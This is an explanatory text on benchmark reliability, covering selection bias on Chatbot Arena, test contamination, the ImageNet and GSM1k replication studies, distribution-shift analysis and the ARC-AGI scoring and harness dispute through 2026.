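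Picking the best of several versions can mislead even when every question is new. On the website Chatbot Arena, members of the public enter any prompt they like and vote for the better of two unnamed models' replies. A statistical model similar to the one behind chess ratings turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that the organisers let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period.

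To see how much luck was involved, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model. With 27 identical copies and the same margins, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

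A company's versions usually differ, so some of the gain from choosing the highest scorer is real. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and if Arena users truly preferred the first, choosing it was sensible. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that differed in true skill, so the gain they calculate comes partly from better models and partly from luck. They also give inconsistent figures for this gain, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The evidence that selection inflates scores is solid, but the amount is uncertain. The organisers could remove the part due to luck by scoring the chosen version only on votes cast after the company chose it.

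Private testing also gives companies more of the questions that Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions from the Arena. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when trained with 70% Arena data, but it gained little on other tasks. It had become better at the kind of question Arena users ask, and testing it on unseen questions from the same users cannot show whether it has improved more broadly.

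Many of the paper's contributors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. This conflict of interest is a reason to be careful with the claims of unfair treatment, but it doesn't affect the result with identical copies, which follows from the size of the error bars.

### Limits on submissions

A tester can also solve the formula for $k$ to find the largest number of systems a set of items can test. With 300 independent items, a margin of ten points and 95% confidence, the limit is ten systems. This assumes that all ten were fixed beforehand, so the tester should treat scores from later rounds of tuning as provisional and base the final result on items used only once, as Kaggle does.

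Developers should do most of their tuning on a validation set. Brown and colleagues describe the usual practice of setting aside 10% to 20% of the training data for this. Developers can compare versions on that set as often as they like, and then need the tester's items only for the few best ones.

The limit should apply to each organisation rather than each account, and it should count versions the organisation never releases. Singh and colleagues recommend allowing at most three private versions at a time and permanently publishing every score. Publication matters more than the exact limit, because readers who know that a company tried 27 versions can allow for luck in its best score.

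The tester should also reveal as little as possible with each score. A total out of 120 has 121 possible values, or about seven bits of information, while a list of which puzzles the system solved contains 120 bits. Dwork and colleagues prove that if everything a developer has learned fits into $b$ bits, the chance of a misleading result is at most $2^b$ times what it would be on fresh items, so item-by-item results can use up a set very quickly. Rounding gives little protection unless it is coarse. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt wrote, but their attack works on 4,000 items even when scores are rounded to 1.5 points. Withholding small improvements, as the Ladder does, protects the set better.

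### When to retire an item

Some items are spent after a single use, such as those a developer has received in readable form. For the rest, the tester can set the conditions for retirement before the first test. Any one of these should be enough:

- The number of systems tested has reached the limit that the tester calculated from the size of the set.
- Systems do clearly better on the used items than on a reserve that nobody has used. The tester has to split one pool of items at random to create the reserve, so that both halves are equally hard. With 300 in each half, a gap of about ten points will usually show.
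- The best systems fail on only a handful of items. At 98% on 300 items, six failures remain, and some of those may be errors in the answer key.

If a tester replaces the whole set at once, old and new scores can't be compared directly. To link them, the tester can first run a few frozen systems on both sets. If these systems average 62% on the old items and 55% on the new ones, a later system that scores 60% on the new items is probably better than the frozen systems were on average, even though 60% is lower than their 62% on the old items.

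## Explaining a drop on new items

Suppose a few frozen systems average 62% on a tester's old items and 55% on the new ones. The new items may be harder, the systems may have trained on the old ones, or the tester may have drawn an unlucky sample. The drop is evidence about how the systems handle unfamiliar inputs only if the tester can rule out or allow for these explanations.

### Three parts of a drop

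Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide a drop into three parts. Let $S$ be the old test set and $D$ the process that produced it, and let $S'$ and $D'$ be the new set and its process. If $A$ is a system's accuracy, then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

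- **The adaptivity gap** is how much better the system does on these particular old items than on others from the same source. Adaptive overfitting widens it, and so does contamination.
- **The distribution gap** is how much better the system does on the old kind of item than on the new kind. The new kind may be less familiar, simply harder, or both.
- **The sampling error** is the luck of the draw in the new set, and it shrinks as the tester adds items.

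A tester can measure only $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$, so they can't tell from a single system's scores how large each part is. A seven-point drop could be all adaptivity gap, or it could be a nine-point distribution gap offset by two points of good luck.

Testing on old items that had been kept unused would measure the adaptivity gap directly. Recht and colleagues knew of no such items for the two image tests they wanted to check, so they built new test sets by repeating the original procedures.

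### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. For the new version, Recht and colleagues took 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that the original came from, and two of the researchers labelled them using the original instructions. For the new version of ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the original source, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to check the labels.

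Every model did worse on the new pictures:

| Test | Model | Old pictures | New pictures | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | A standard neural network (ResNet) | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | A method from before deep learning | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | A standard neural network (ResNet) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
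| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Sampling error can't explain drops of this size, because the margin for 10,000 pictures is at most one percentage point either way. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The ImageNet model that did best on the old pictures came third on the new ones, and AlexNet was 64th on both.

Recht and colleagues judged the adaptivity gap by comparing how different models scored on the old and new test pictures. Each point gained on the old pictures went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Developers had tuned their models on the old pictures for years, but if that tuning had produced most of the progress, later models would have gained hardly anything on the new pictures. This is good evidence that the progress was real, though Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have raised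 every model's old score by about the same amount.

They suspected that small differences in labelling had made the new pictures harder. The Mechanical Turk workers saw 48 pictures at a time and selected those that showed, for instance, a goldfish. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool:

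| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the old pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three versions, yet the choice of pictures changed the average score by 14 points, about the same as the range of scores across all the post-AlexNet neural networks they tested.

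### A bias in choosing the pictures

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching process had made the matched version harder than the old pictures. It had seemed no harder because its average selection frequency was 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old pictures.

An example with two piles of coins illustrates the problem. One pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and the other holds fair coins. Somebody flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that landed heads each time. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of their next ten flips will land tails.

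Recht and colleagues had only about ten workers rate each picture, so the selection frequencies were noisy. ImageNet's makers had already filtered the old pictures for quality, while most of the Flickr pool was unfiltered. A high frequency was therefore more likely to be due to chance for a Flickr picture than for an old picture with the same frequency.

Engstrom and colleagues also give a simplified model in which the chosen pictures are a mixture of the intended kind and the unfiltered pool. With one plausible choice of settings and $n$ workers per picture, the unfiltered share is $4/(n+4)$, which is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

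Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers rate each picture. The average frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new pictures were less recognisable. After reweighting the new pictures to match the old ones and correcting for the remaining noise, they estimated that the drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. About 70% of the original drop therefore came from the choice of pictures.

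The correction also weakens one of the arguments against adaptive overfitting. After it, each point gained on the old pictures corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new ones, so later models no longer clearly gained more on the new pictures, though they still showed no sign of diminishing returns. Engstrom and colleagues could not divide the remaining 3.6-point drop between an adaptivity gap and a distribution gap.

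Some of the lost points may come from the scoring. Many photographs show several things, but ImageNet accepts only one label for each. If the label is "mouse" and the model answers "keyboard", it gets no credit even if both are in the picture. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the ImageNet drop to a higher proportion of such pictures in the new set. This explanation may overlap with the selection bias, because workers may also pass over pictures in which the named object is one of several, so the shares of the drop attributed to each can't simply be added.

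Even so, the drop partly reflects a weakness in the models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that people classify the old and new ImageNet pictures about equally well. Engstrom and colleagues identified what had changed between the two sets, but the less frequently selected pictures are noticeably harder only for the models.

### GSM1k: a fresh copy of a school mathematics test

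GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models solved more than 95% of its test problems, and many researchers suspected that some models had been trained on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the data company Scale AI paid people to write a similar set of new problems, GSM1k, without help from language models.

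They matched its difficulty to that of GSM8k in three steps:

1. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems that took a certain number of steps to solve, and wrote a new problem that took the same number.
2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,375 passed a final review.
3. Zhang and colleagues dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

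Three checks tested whether the new problems matched those in GSM8k. People who saw four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In another check, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, but that is too few people to rule out a modest difference in difficulty. The third check used models that predate GSM8k. It was almost worthless because the largest version of GPT-2 solved only 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new ones, and scores that low could hardly show a difference in difficulty.

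The results for six of the roughly 60 models were:

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change in points, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2 |

The most convincing evidence comes from comparing Phi-2 with Llama-2-70B. They did about equally well on the old problems, so if the new problems were harder, both should have done worse. Only Phi-2's score fell by more than chance would explain, so its drop probably comes from how its developers trained or chose it. Even so, Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, which it can't have done by remembering answers.

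The size of a drop also depends on the prompt. With the standard prompt, which included five solved GSM8k problems as examples, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL solved 18.7% of the old problems and 21.7% of the new ones. With examples from elsewhere and a different answer format, it solved 76.0% of the old problems and 69.6% of the new ones, a drop of about six points instead of a gain of three. A preview version of Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped half a point with the standard prompt and 3.5 points with the other. The finding that the leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop is therefore less certain than the main results suggest.

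Contamination seems to explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k test problems tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd lost seven points although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8k problems, lost almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on very similar problems, or chose between versions of a model by their GSM8k scores.

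They promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest. Once it is public, a comparison of newer models needs another fresh set.

### Separating memory from novelty

Later studies try to isolate contamination more precisely. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares models' scores on each published item and on a paraphrase of it. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, so a better score on the original wording suggests memorisation. Comparing models by training cutoff doesn't work well, because newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen the items.

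The conclusion about leaderboards in that title conflicts with results from MMLU-CF, a decontaminated rebuild of the widely used multiple-choice test MMLU. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that models scored lower on the rebuilt test and that their ranking changed. However, rebuilding a test can alter its difficulty and style as well as remove leaked items, so contamination may not have caused the changes in rank.

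Paraphrases have two weaknesses as a check. A paraphrase may be clumsier than the original, which could lower the score of a model that has seen neither. The tester can allow for this by also paraphrasing some unpublished items. A model may also have trained on paraphrases. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level. That model would probably do well on both wordings, so only new items would reveal the contamination.

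If the training text is available, a tester can search it for the items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of MMLU's items in DCLM-baseline, a large public collection of web text. But finding an item doesn't prove that training on it raised the score. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a model can store an item without using it to answer, as may have happened with Llemma.

A distribution shift can also make contamination tests give wrong results. One such test compares a model's behaviour on suspect text with its behaviour on machine-written text of the same kind. If the two texts aren't similar enough, the difference in behaviour looks like memorisation. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), a calibration test for this method agreed with the known truth in 12 of 32 cases. When the machine-written text matched the suspect text more closely, it agreed in 23.

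The most informative design tests a model on several versions of the items. Suppose it scores 90% on published items, 87% on paraphrases, 84% on fresh items of the same kind and 70% on items of a new kind. If the sets are large and the versions are equally hard, three points of the score on published items come from the exact wording, and another three come from knowing the problems in some other form or from tuning. The 14-point drop between fresh items of the same kind and items of a new kind is the distribution gap.

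### Accuracy on the line

A drop that follows a regular pattern across all systems needs a different explanation from one that affects only a few. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 image models on pictures like those in their training data and on pictures from other sources. For many kinds of difference between the two sets, they could predict a model's score on the unfamiliar pictures almost exactly from its score on the familiar kind.

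The points form a straight line if both scores are on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 61%. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the models' new scores for the rebuilt ImageNet and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Models from before deep learning lay on the same lines in the CIFAR-10 tests.

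Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each system a skill $s$ and each item a difficulty $\tau$, and let the chance of a right answer be $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the difficulties follow a normal distribution with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both sets, but the average rises from $\mu$ to $\mu'$. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{new}) = \Phi^{-1}(A_{old}) - \frac{\mu'-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}},$$

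so every system moves down the probit scale by the same amount. The CIFAR-10 results fit this well. The best model lost 2.9 points and the method from before deep learning lost 12.5, but on the probit scale both fell by 0.45. Recht and colleagues took the smaller loss as a sign that better models are more robust. It may only reflect how little room there is near 100%.

A tester can also use the line to predict the drop. On the rebuilt ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found that the new score was about 1.11 times the old one, minus 20.2 points. A model with 80% on the old pictures should therefore get about 69% on the new ones. If it gets only 60%, the extra nine-point drop is specific to that model, and contamination is one possible cause.

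#### Where the pattern breaks

Camelyon17 tests whether models can detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. An ordinary held-out score is therefore almost useless for predicting how such a model will do elsewhere.

The line also fit poorly when Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, accounting for only 44% of the variation. It accounted for 93% when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the pattern, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse under the shift.

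A model's earlier training can move it off the line relating accuracy on the old test set to accuracy on the new one. Miller and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10 pictures after training them only on ImageNet, so their training should not have favoured the old test set over the new one. These models lost less accuracy than models trained on CIFAR-10, which suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on the old kind of picture. But they still lost some accuracy, so the new pictures also seem to be harder for current models.

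All these results come from image models. People testing language models or robots should first run a dozen or so systems on both sets to check whether the scores fall along a line they can use for comparison.

### Comparing the drop with people's

As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, people's results can help to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. Suppose people who have seen none of the items take both sets, and so does the system:

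| | Old items | New items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| System | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

If the new items are five points harder for everyone, the system should have scored 85%. It scored 70%, so 15 points remain:

$$(90-70)-(95-90)=15.$$

As with the games, this calculation assumes that the same items are hard for people and for the system. Small print slows a person down but may not affect a program that reads the text directly. The calculation also assumes that the new items are no more unfamiliar to people than the old ones. If the change puzzles people as well, subtracting their drop removes some of the effect the tester wants to measure. With 100 items in each set, the system's drop alone also has a margin of error from chance of about 11 points either way.

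A less obvious assumption is that five points mean the same at 95% as at 90%. People who already score 95% have little room to show a change in difficulty, a problem known as a ceiling effect. A second example makes this worse, with people going from 99% to 97% and the system from 80% to 60%. The system's unexplained drop then depends heavily on how the tester thinks difficulty works:

| Assumed effect of harder items | First example | Second example |
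|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses the same number of points | Expected 85%; 15 points unexplained | Expected 78%; 18 points unexplained |
| Everyone falls equally on the probit scale | Expected 82%; 12 points unexplained | Expected 65%; 5 points unexplained |
| Everyone's failures grow by the same factor | Expected 80%; 10 points unexplained | Expected 40%; the system did 20 points better |

In the first example, all three assumptions leave a sizeable drop to explain. In the second, the tester could report anything from a serious weakness to a surprising strength, depending on which assumption they make.

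In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) return to a point that the psychologist Geoff Loftus made in 1978. When one group's score drops more than another's, a change of scale can make the difference between the drops disappear, unless the scores cross. Suppose a system scores 97% on the old items and 70% on the new ones, while people score 95% and 90%. The system starts ahead of people and ends behind them, so its drop is larger than theirs on any scale.

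The tester can avoid most of the problem by comparing the system with people who do equally well on the old items. In the first example, these would be people who score about 90%. But some people will have reached 90% by luck, and the same problem affected the selection of images for the new ImageNet set. So the tester should pick people by their scores on one half of the old items and use the other half for the comparison.

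*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) came close to this design. People and models answered questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test based on Wikipedia articles, and new questions about other texts. People's scores, out of 100, fell by 0.1 on New York Times articles, 2.9 on text from Reddit and 3.0 on text from Amazon. People and the best models scored about the same on the original test, but people scored much higher on all three new sets. Because their original scores were so close, the choice of scale can't explain why the models did worse than people on the new sets.

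A second system that has trained on the new kind of item can also serve as the comparison. If it does well, the items are not too hard for systems of that type. CALVIN and π0.5 used this check for unseen rooms. It takes more resources than a human trial, but the tester doesn't have to assume that people and machines find the same things hard.

### When no drop appears

A system may score as well on new items as on old ones because it generalises, or because the new items are too similar to the old ones. *Benchmark Contamination* calls the second case "distributional" contamination. The items are new and secret, but the system has seen so many others with the same structure that it can skip the reasoning they were meant to test.

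GPT-4o's equal scores on GSM8k and GSM1k are evidence that it had not simply memorised the GSM8k answers. But GSM1k's writers were told to produce problems almost the same as those in GSM8k, and people could barely tell the two sets apart, so the scores do not show whether GPT-4o could solve a kind of problem it had not practised.

New items can also hide a real drop if they are slightly easier than the old ones. Several leading models did better on GSM1k than on GSM8k, so a model whose score stayed the same might have lost a point or two on equally hard items. If a system scores 99% on both sets, both may be too easy to show a drop.

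A tester can check whether the items are new enough by running a program that only looks up the most similar old item and reuses its solution with the new names and numbers. If the program passes, the items are too close to the old ones. The tester can also gradually make the items less like the old ones, as with the office agent's four sets of tasks.

### Which check for which explanation

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that supports the explanation |
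|---|---|---|
| Chance | Calculate the margin for both sets and add items | The drop lies within the margin or disappears with more items |
| Developers tuned the system to the old items | Test it on a random reserve of the old items that nobody has used | It does worse on the reserve than on the used items |
| The system trained on the old items | Compare the original wording, paraphrases and fresh items of the same kind | It does best on the original wording, or worse only on the fresh items |
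| The new items are harder | Test people, or other systems with the same old score | They fall by a similar amount |
| The tester's selection made the new items harder | Have new raters judge both sets again | The sets no longer match |
| The scoring rejects good answers | Have people review the answers marked wrong | More of the rejected answers are acceptable in the new set |
| The prompt or answer format affects one set more | Repeat both tests with another prompt | The drop changes size or direction |
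| The new kind of item is unfamiliar | Train a comparable system on that kind of item | The second system does much better on the new items |
| No drop, because the new items are too similar | Run a program that reuses the nearest old solution, then make the items more different | The program passes, or a drop appears as the items change |

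## The ARC-AGI tests, 2019 to 2026

The ARC-AGI tests include most of the precautions available to a careful tester. The official items are secret, each has its own rule, and members of the public try them first to confirm that people can solve them. Even so, the best score on secret items of the first version rose from about 20% in 2020 to 97.5% in 2026. On the third version, it rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six months. AI systems may have become much better at solving new problems, or developers may have become good at preparing them for this kind of problem.

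### One puzzle and five years of contests

An ARC-AGI-1 task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a rule, plus one grid to which the solver must apply it. In one public task, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. The second is identical except that yellow fills every area the lines enclose. If an outline has a gap, the area inside stays black. The solver gets a new grid of green lines and must return the finished version with every cell correct.

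Other tasks have other rules, such as continuing a pattern or sliding an object until it hits a wall, so a program that can only fill enclosed areas will fail nearly all of them. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 task. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people need about 300 seconds.

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations, such as rotating or recolouring, for one that fitted the examples. This approach dominated for the next three years. In Chollet's terms, much of the solution came from the developers, who had guessed what the private tasks would need.

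In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which treats each new task as a small training set. The system typically makes extra examples by rotating the given grids or swapping their colours, then briefly trains its neural network on them before answering. Developers no longer have to foresee every rule, because the network changes with each task.

The 2025 contest moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues report that the winning team, Nvidia's NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set, while the runner-up scored 16.53%. NVARC generated synthetic puzzles, trained a small language model on them, and added test-time training during the contest. Its score reflects both practice on similar puzzles and adaptation to new ones. Running the system once without the synthetic puzzles and once without test-time training would show how much each contributed.

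The 24% also reflects the contest's $50 budget. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the budget had to cover 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task, and NVARC used about 20 cents per task. Running commercial models can cost far more. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 90.4% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. When that test came out in March 2025, language models without a reasoning stage scored 0%, according to ARC Prize (2025).

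### Covering a format without a leak

The ARC Prize Foundation attributes such scores only partly to reasoning. It suspects that models have trained on so many generated puzzles that few of the secret ones are unfamiliar, even if none leaked. The argument in *ARC-AGI-3* depends on reasoning models being able to adapt a known method slightly, so that a practice puzzle only has to be similar to the secret one.

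If a model has practised filling enclosed areas with yellow and colouring the largest object red, a secret puzzle that requires colouring the largest enclosed area red differs only slightly from what it has practised. After millions of practice puzzles, most secret puzzles may be that similar to ones the model has already done.

NVARC's entry confirms that strong teams generate puzzles for their models to practice on. It also suggests that such practice has limits, since NVARC's small model still failed three-quarters of the private tasks. Those limits may not apply to a large company, which can afford a much bigger model and many more puzzles.

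For commercial models, the foundation's evidence is the trace in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's unstated colour code, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". A model that randomly matched ten colours to ten numbers would get both right only once in 90 tries on average, so Gemini almost certainly knew the code. But it could have learned the code as easily from a few hundred public puzzles as from millions of generated ones, and the trace doesn't show how many points this familiarity added to its score.

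A tester could find out more by replacing the numbers with random letters, which leaves every rule intact. A sharp fall in a model's score would show that the model depends on the familiar notation. If the score barely changes, the model may still have practised the rules themselves, so the tester also needs secret puzzles whose rules have no counterpart among the public ones. The foundation used this second method in ARC-AGI-3, whose private games share few mechanics with the public ones.

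In March 2026, models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, although its public puzzles had been available for more than six years, so memorised answers alone evidently don't help a model much. This fits the foundation's argument and real progress equally well, because the practice the foundation describes teaches a way of reasoning rather than a list of answers.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a level

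In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the rules and goal of a small video game by playing it. Its score depends on how many actions it needs. ARC Prize compares the system's count $a$ with a human baseline $h$ for each completed level:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves does not add to a system's count, however long it takes. The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. If the number of these players is even, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts.

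Suppose six people complete a level in 14, 17, 20, 24, 30 and 41 actions. The baseline is 24, and a system that needs 30 scores $(24/30)^2$, or 64%. Before 14 April 2026 the same system would have scored half as much. Until then, the baseline was the second-best person, here 17, and no level could earn more than 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The two rules compare as follows:

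| System's actions | Score under the launch rule | Score since 14 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 115% |
| 20 | 72% | 115% |
| 30 | 32% | 64% |
| 48 | 13% | 25% |
| Level not completed | 0% | 0% |

The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which allows a maximum of 132%, but the paper's text and the current documentation both give the maximum as 115%. The difference matters only for levels on which a system is faster than people.

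Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. A system that completes only the first four levels can score at most $(1+2+3+4)/21$, or 48%, however quickly it plays. Since a system can earn 115% on a level it completes quickly, it can still get 100% for a game in which it was slower than people on one level. The final score is the average over all games.

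Very different systems can therefore score 25%. One might finish every game but need twice as many actions as people, while another might play a quarter of the games as efficiently as people and make no progress in the rest.

#### Which rule applies to which result

The ARC Prize Foundation changed the rule partly because luck affected scores. On at least one level, a player who made the wrong early choice could no longer reach the lowest action count, and so scored much lower against a baseline set by the second-best person. The foundation put the overall effect of the change at half a percentage point for both people and AI. The effect is much larger on the level in the worked example, but AI systems then completed so few levels that most of their scores were zero under either rule.

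Half a point is negligible for the July and September results, which use the median rule, but it equals the best score at release, 0.50%. That figure comes from a version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated 20 April, which describes the new rule but labels the scores as those at release, so either rule may have produced it. Either way, the models of March 2026 could hardly play the games.

The April update also included new versions of 15 of the 25 public games, which may cause public scores from before and after it to differ.

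### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The official results all come from the 55 semi-private games:

| Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Best score at release, March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Original prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Original prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Revised prompt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard harness, July |
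| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness, September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Harness with OpenAI's context management, September |

The scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the prompt changed with the next model. Under the original prompt, GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with just a move, such as "ACTION1". Only the reply carried over to the next turn, so these models had no notes from earlier turns. The revised prompt states explicitly that the reply will carry over.

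ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore come from the new prompt. The Claude models are easier to compare with one another, since they were already writing out their reasoning under the old prompt. The rise from 1.5% for Opus 4.8 to 30.2% for Opus 5 is far too large to be chance, even with only 55 games.

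ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning effort setting, "high", and the model might have done better if allowed to reason for longer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's score on the standard harness rose with reasoning effort, from 17.5% at low to 54.8% at high and 62.7% at the maximum.

A score near 100% is well above an ordinary person's score. OpenAI estimates from records of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, because many people never finish a game. The human baseline for each level includes only people who completed it. With its own context management and maximum effort, Astra beat that baseline on 96% of the levels and used about half as many actions per level on average.

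ARC Prize found that the strongest models either fail to grasp a game or play it about as efficiently as people do, although before the launch it had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve. Opus 5's score of 30.2% is therefore more likely to reflect good play on a minority of the levels than inefficient play on all of them.

### The dispute over memory

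OpenAI objected that the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, had been erasing its models' memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, identifies two problems:

- **Lost reasoning.** The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes on them, but not the thinking that had led to them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn.
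- **Lost history.** Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell there is room for at most 42 whole frames. The sixth level of the public game vc33 takes a person about 50 actions.

OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. The model kept its reasoning, and when a conversation grew too long, a summary replaced the older part (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

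Both of those figures are for the 25 public games, so the new settings tripled the score. The official 7.8% is for the semi-private games, so part of the fivefold difference between 7.8% and 38.3% comes from the change of games. For the same reason, 38.3% does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5, which scored 30.2%.

OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, and a score on public games is poor evidence of how a model handles new ones. But changing the settings raised the same model's score on the same games from 13.3% to 38.3%, so prior exposure to the games is unlikely to explain the gain. Other people can also repeat the test.

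The foundation had described its test as even-handed because people and AI systems received the same information about each game. But people could remember what they had been thinking ten moves earlier. A person who had only a few notes and forgot everything else after each move would also do badly, and their score would be a poor measure of their ability to learn a new game.

Chollet largely accepted the point. He told The Decoder that a harness must not be custom-made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but that general settings a company offers to all its customers are acceptable if the tester reports them and their cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal.

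By September ARC Prize had adopted two harnesses and promised to report both. On the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's results varied greatly between them:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
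| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

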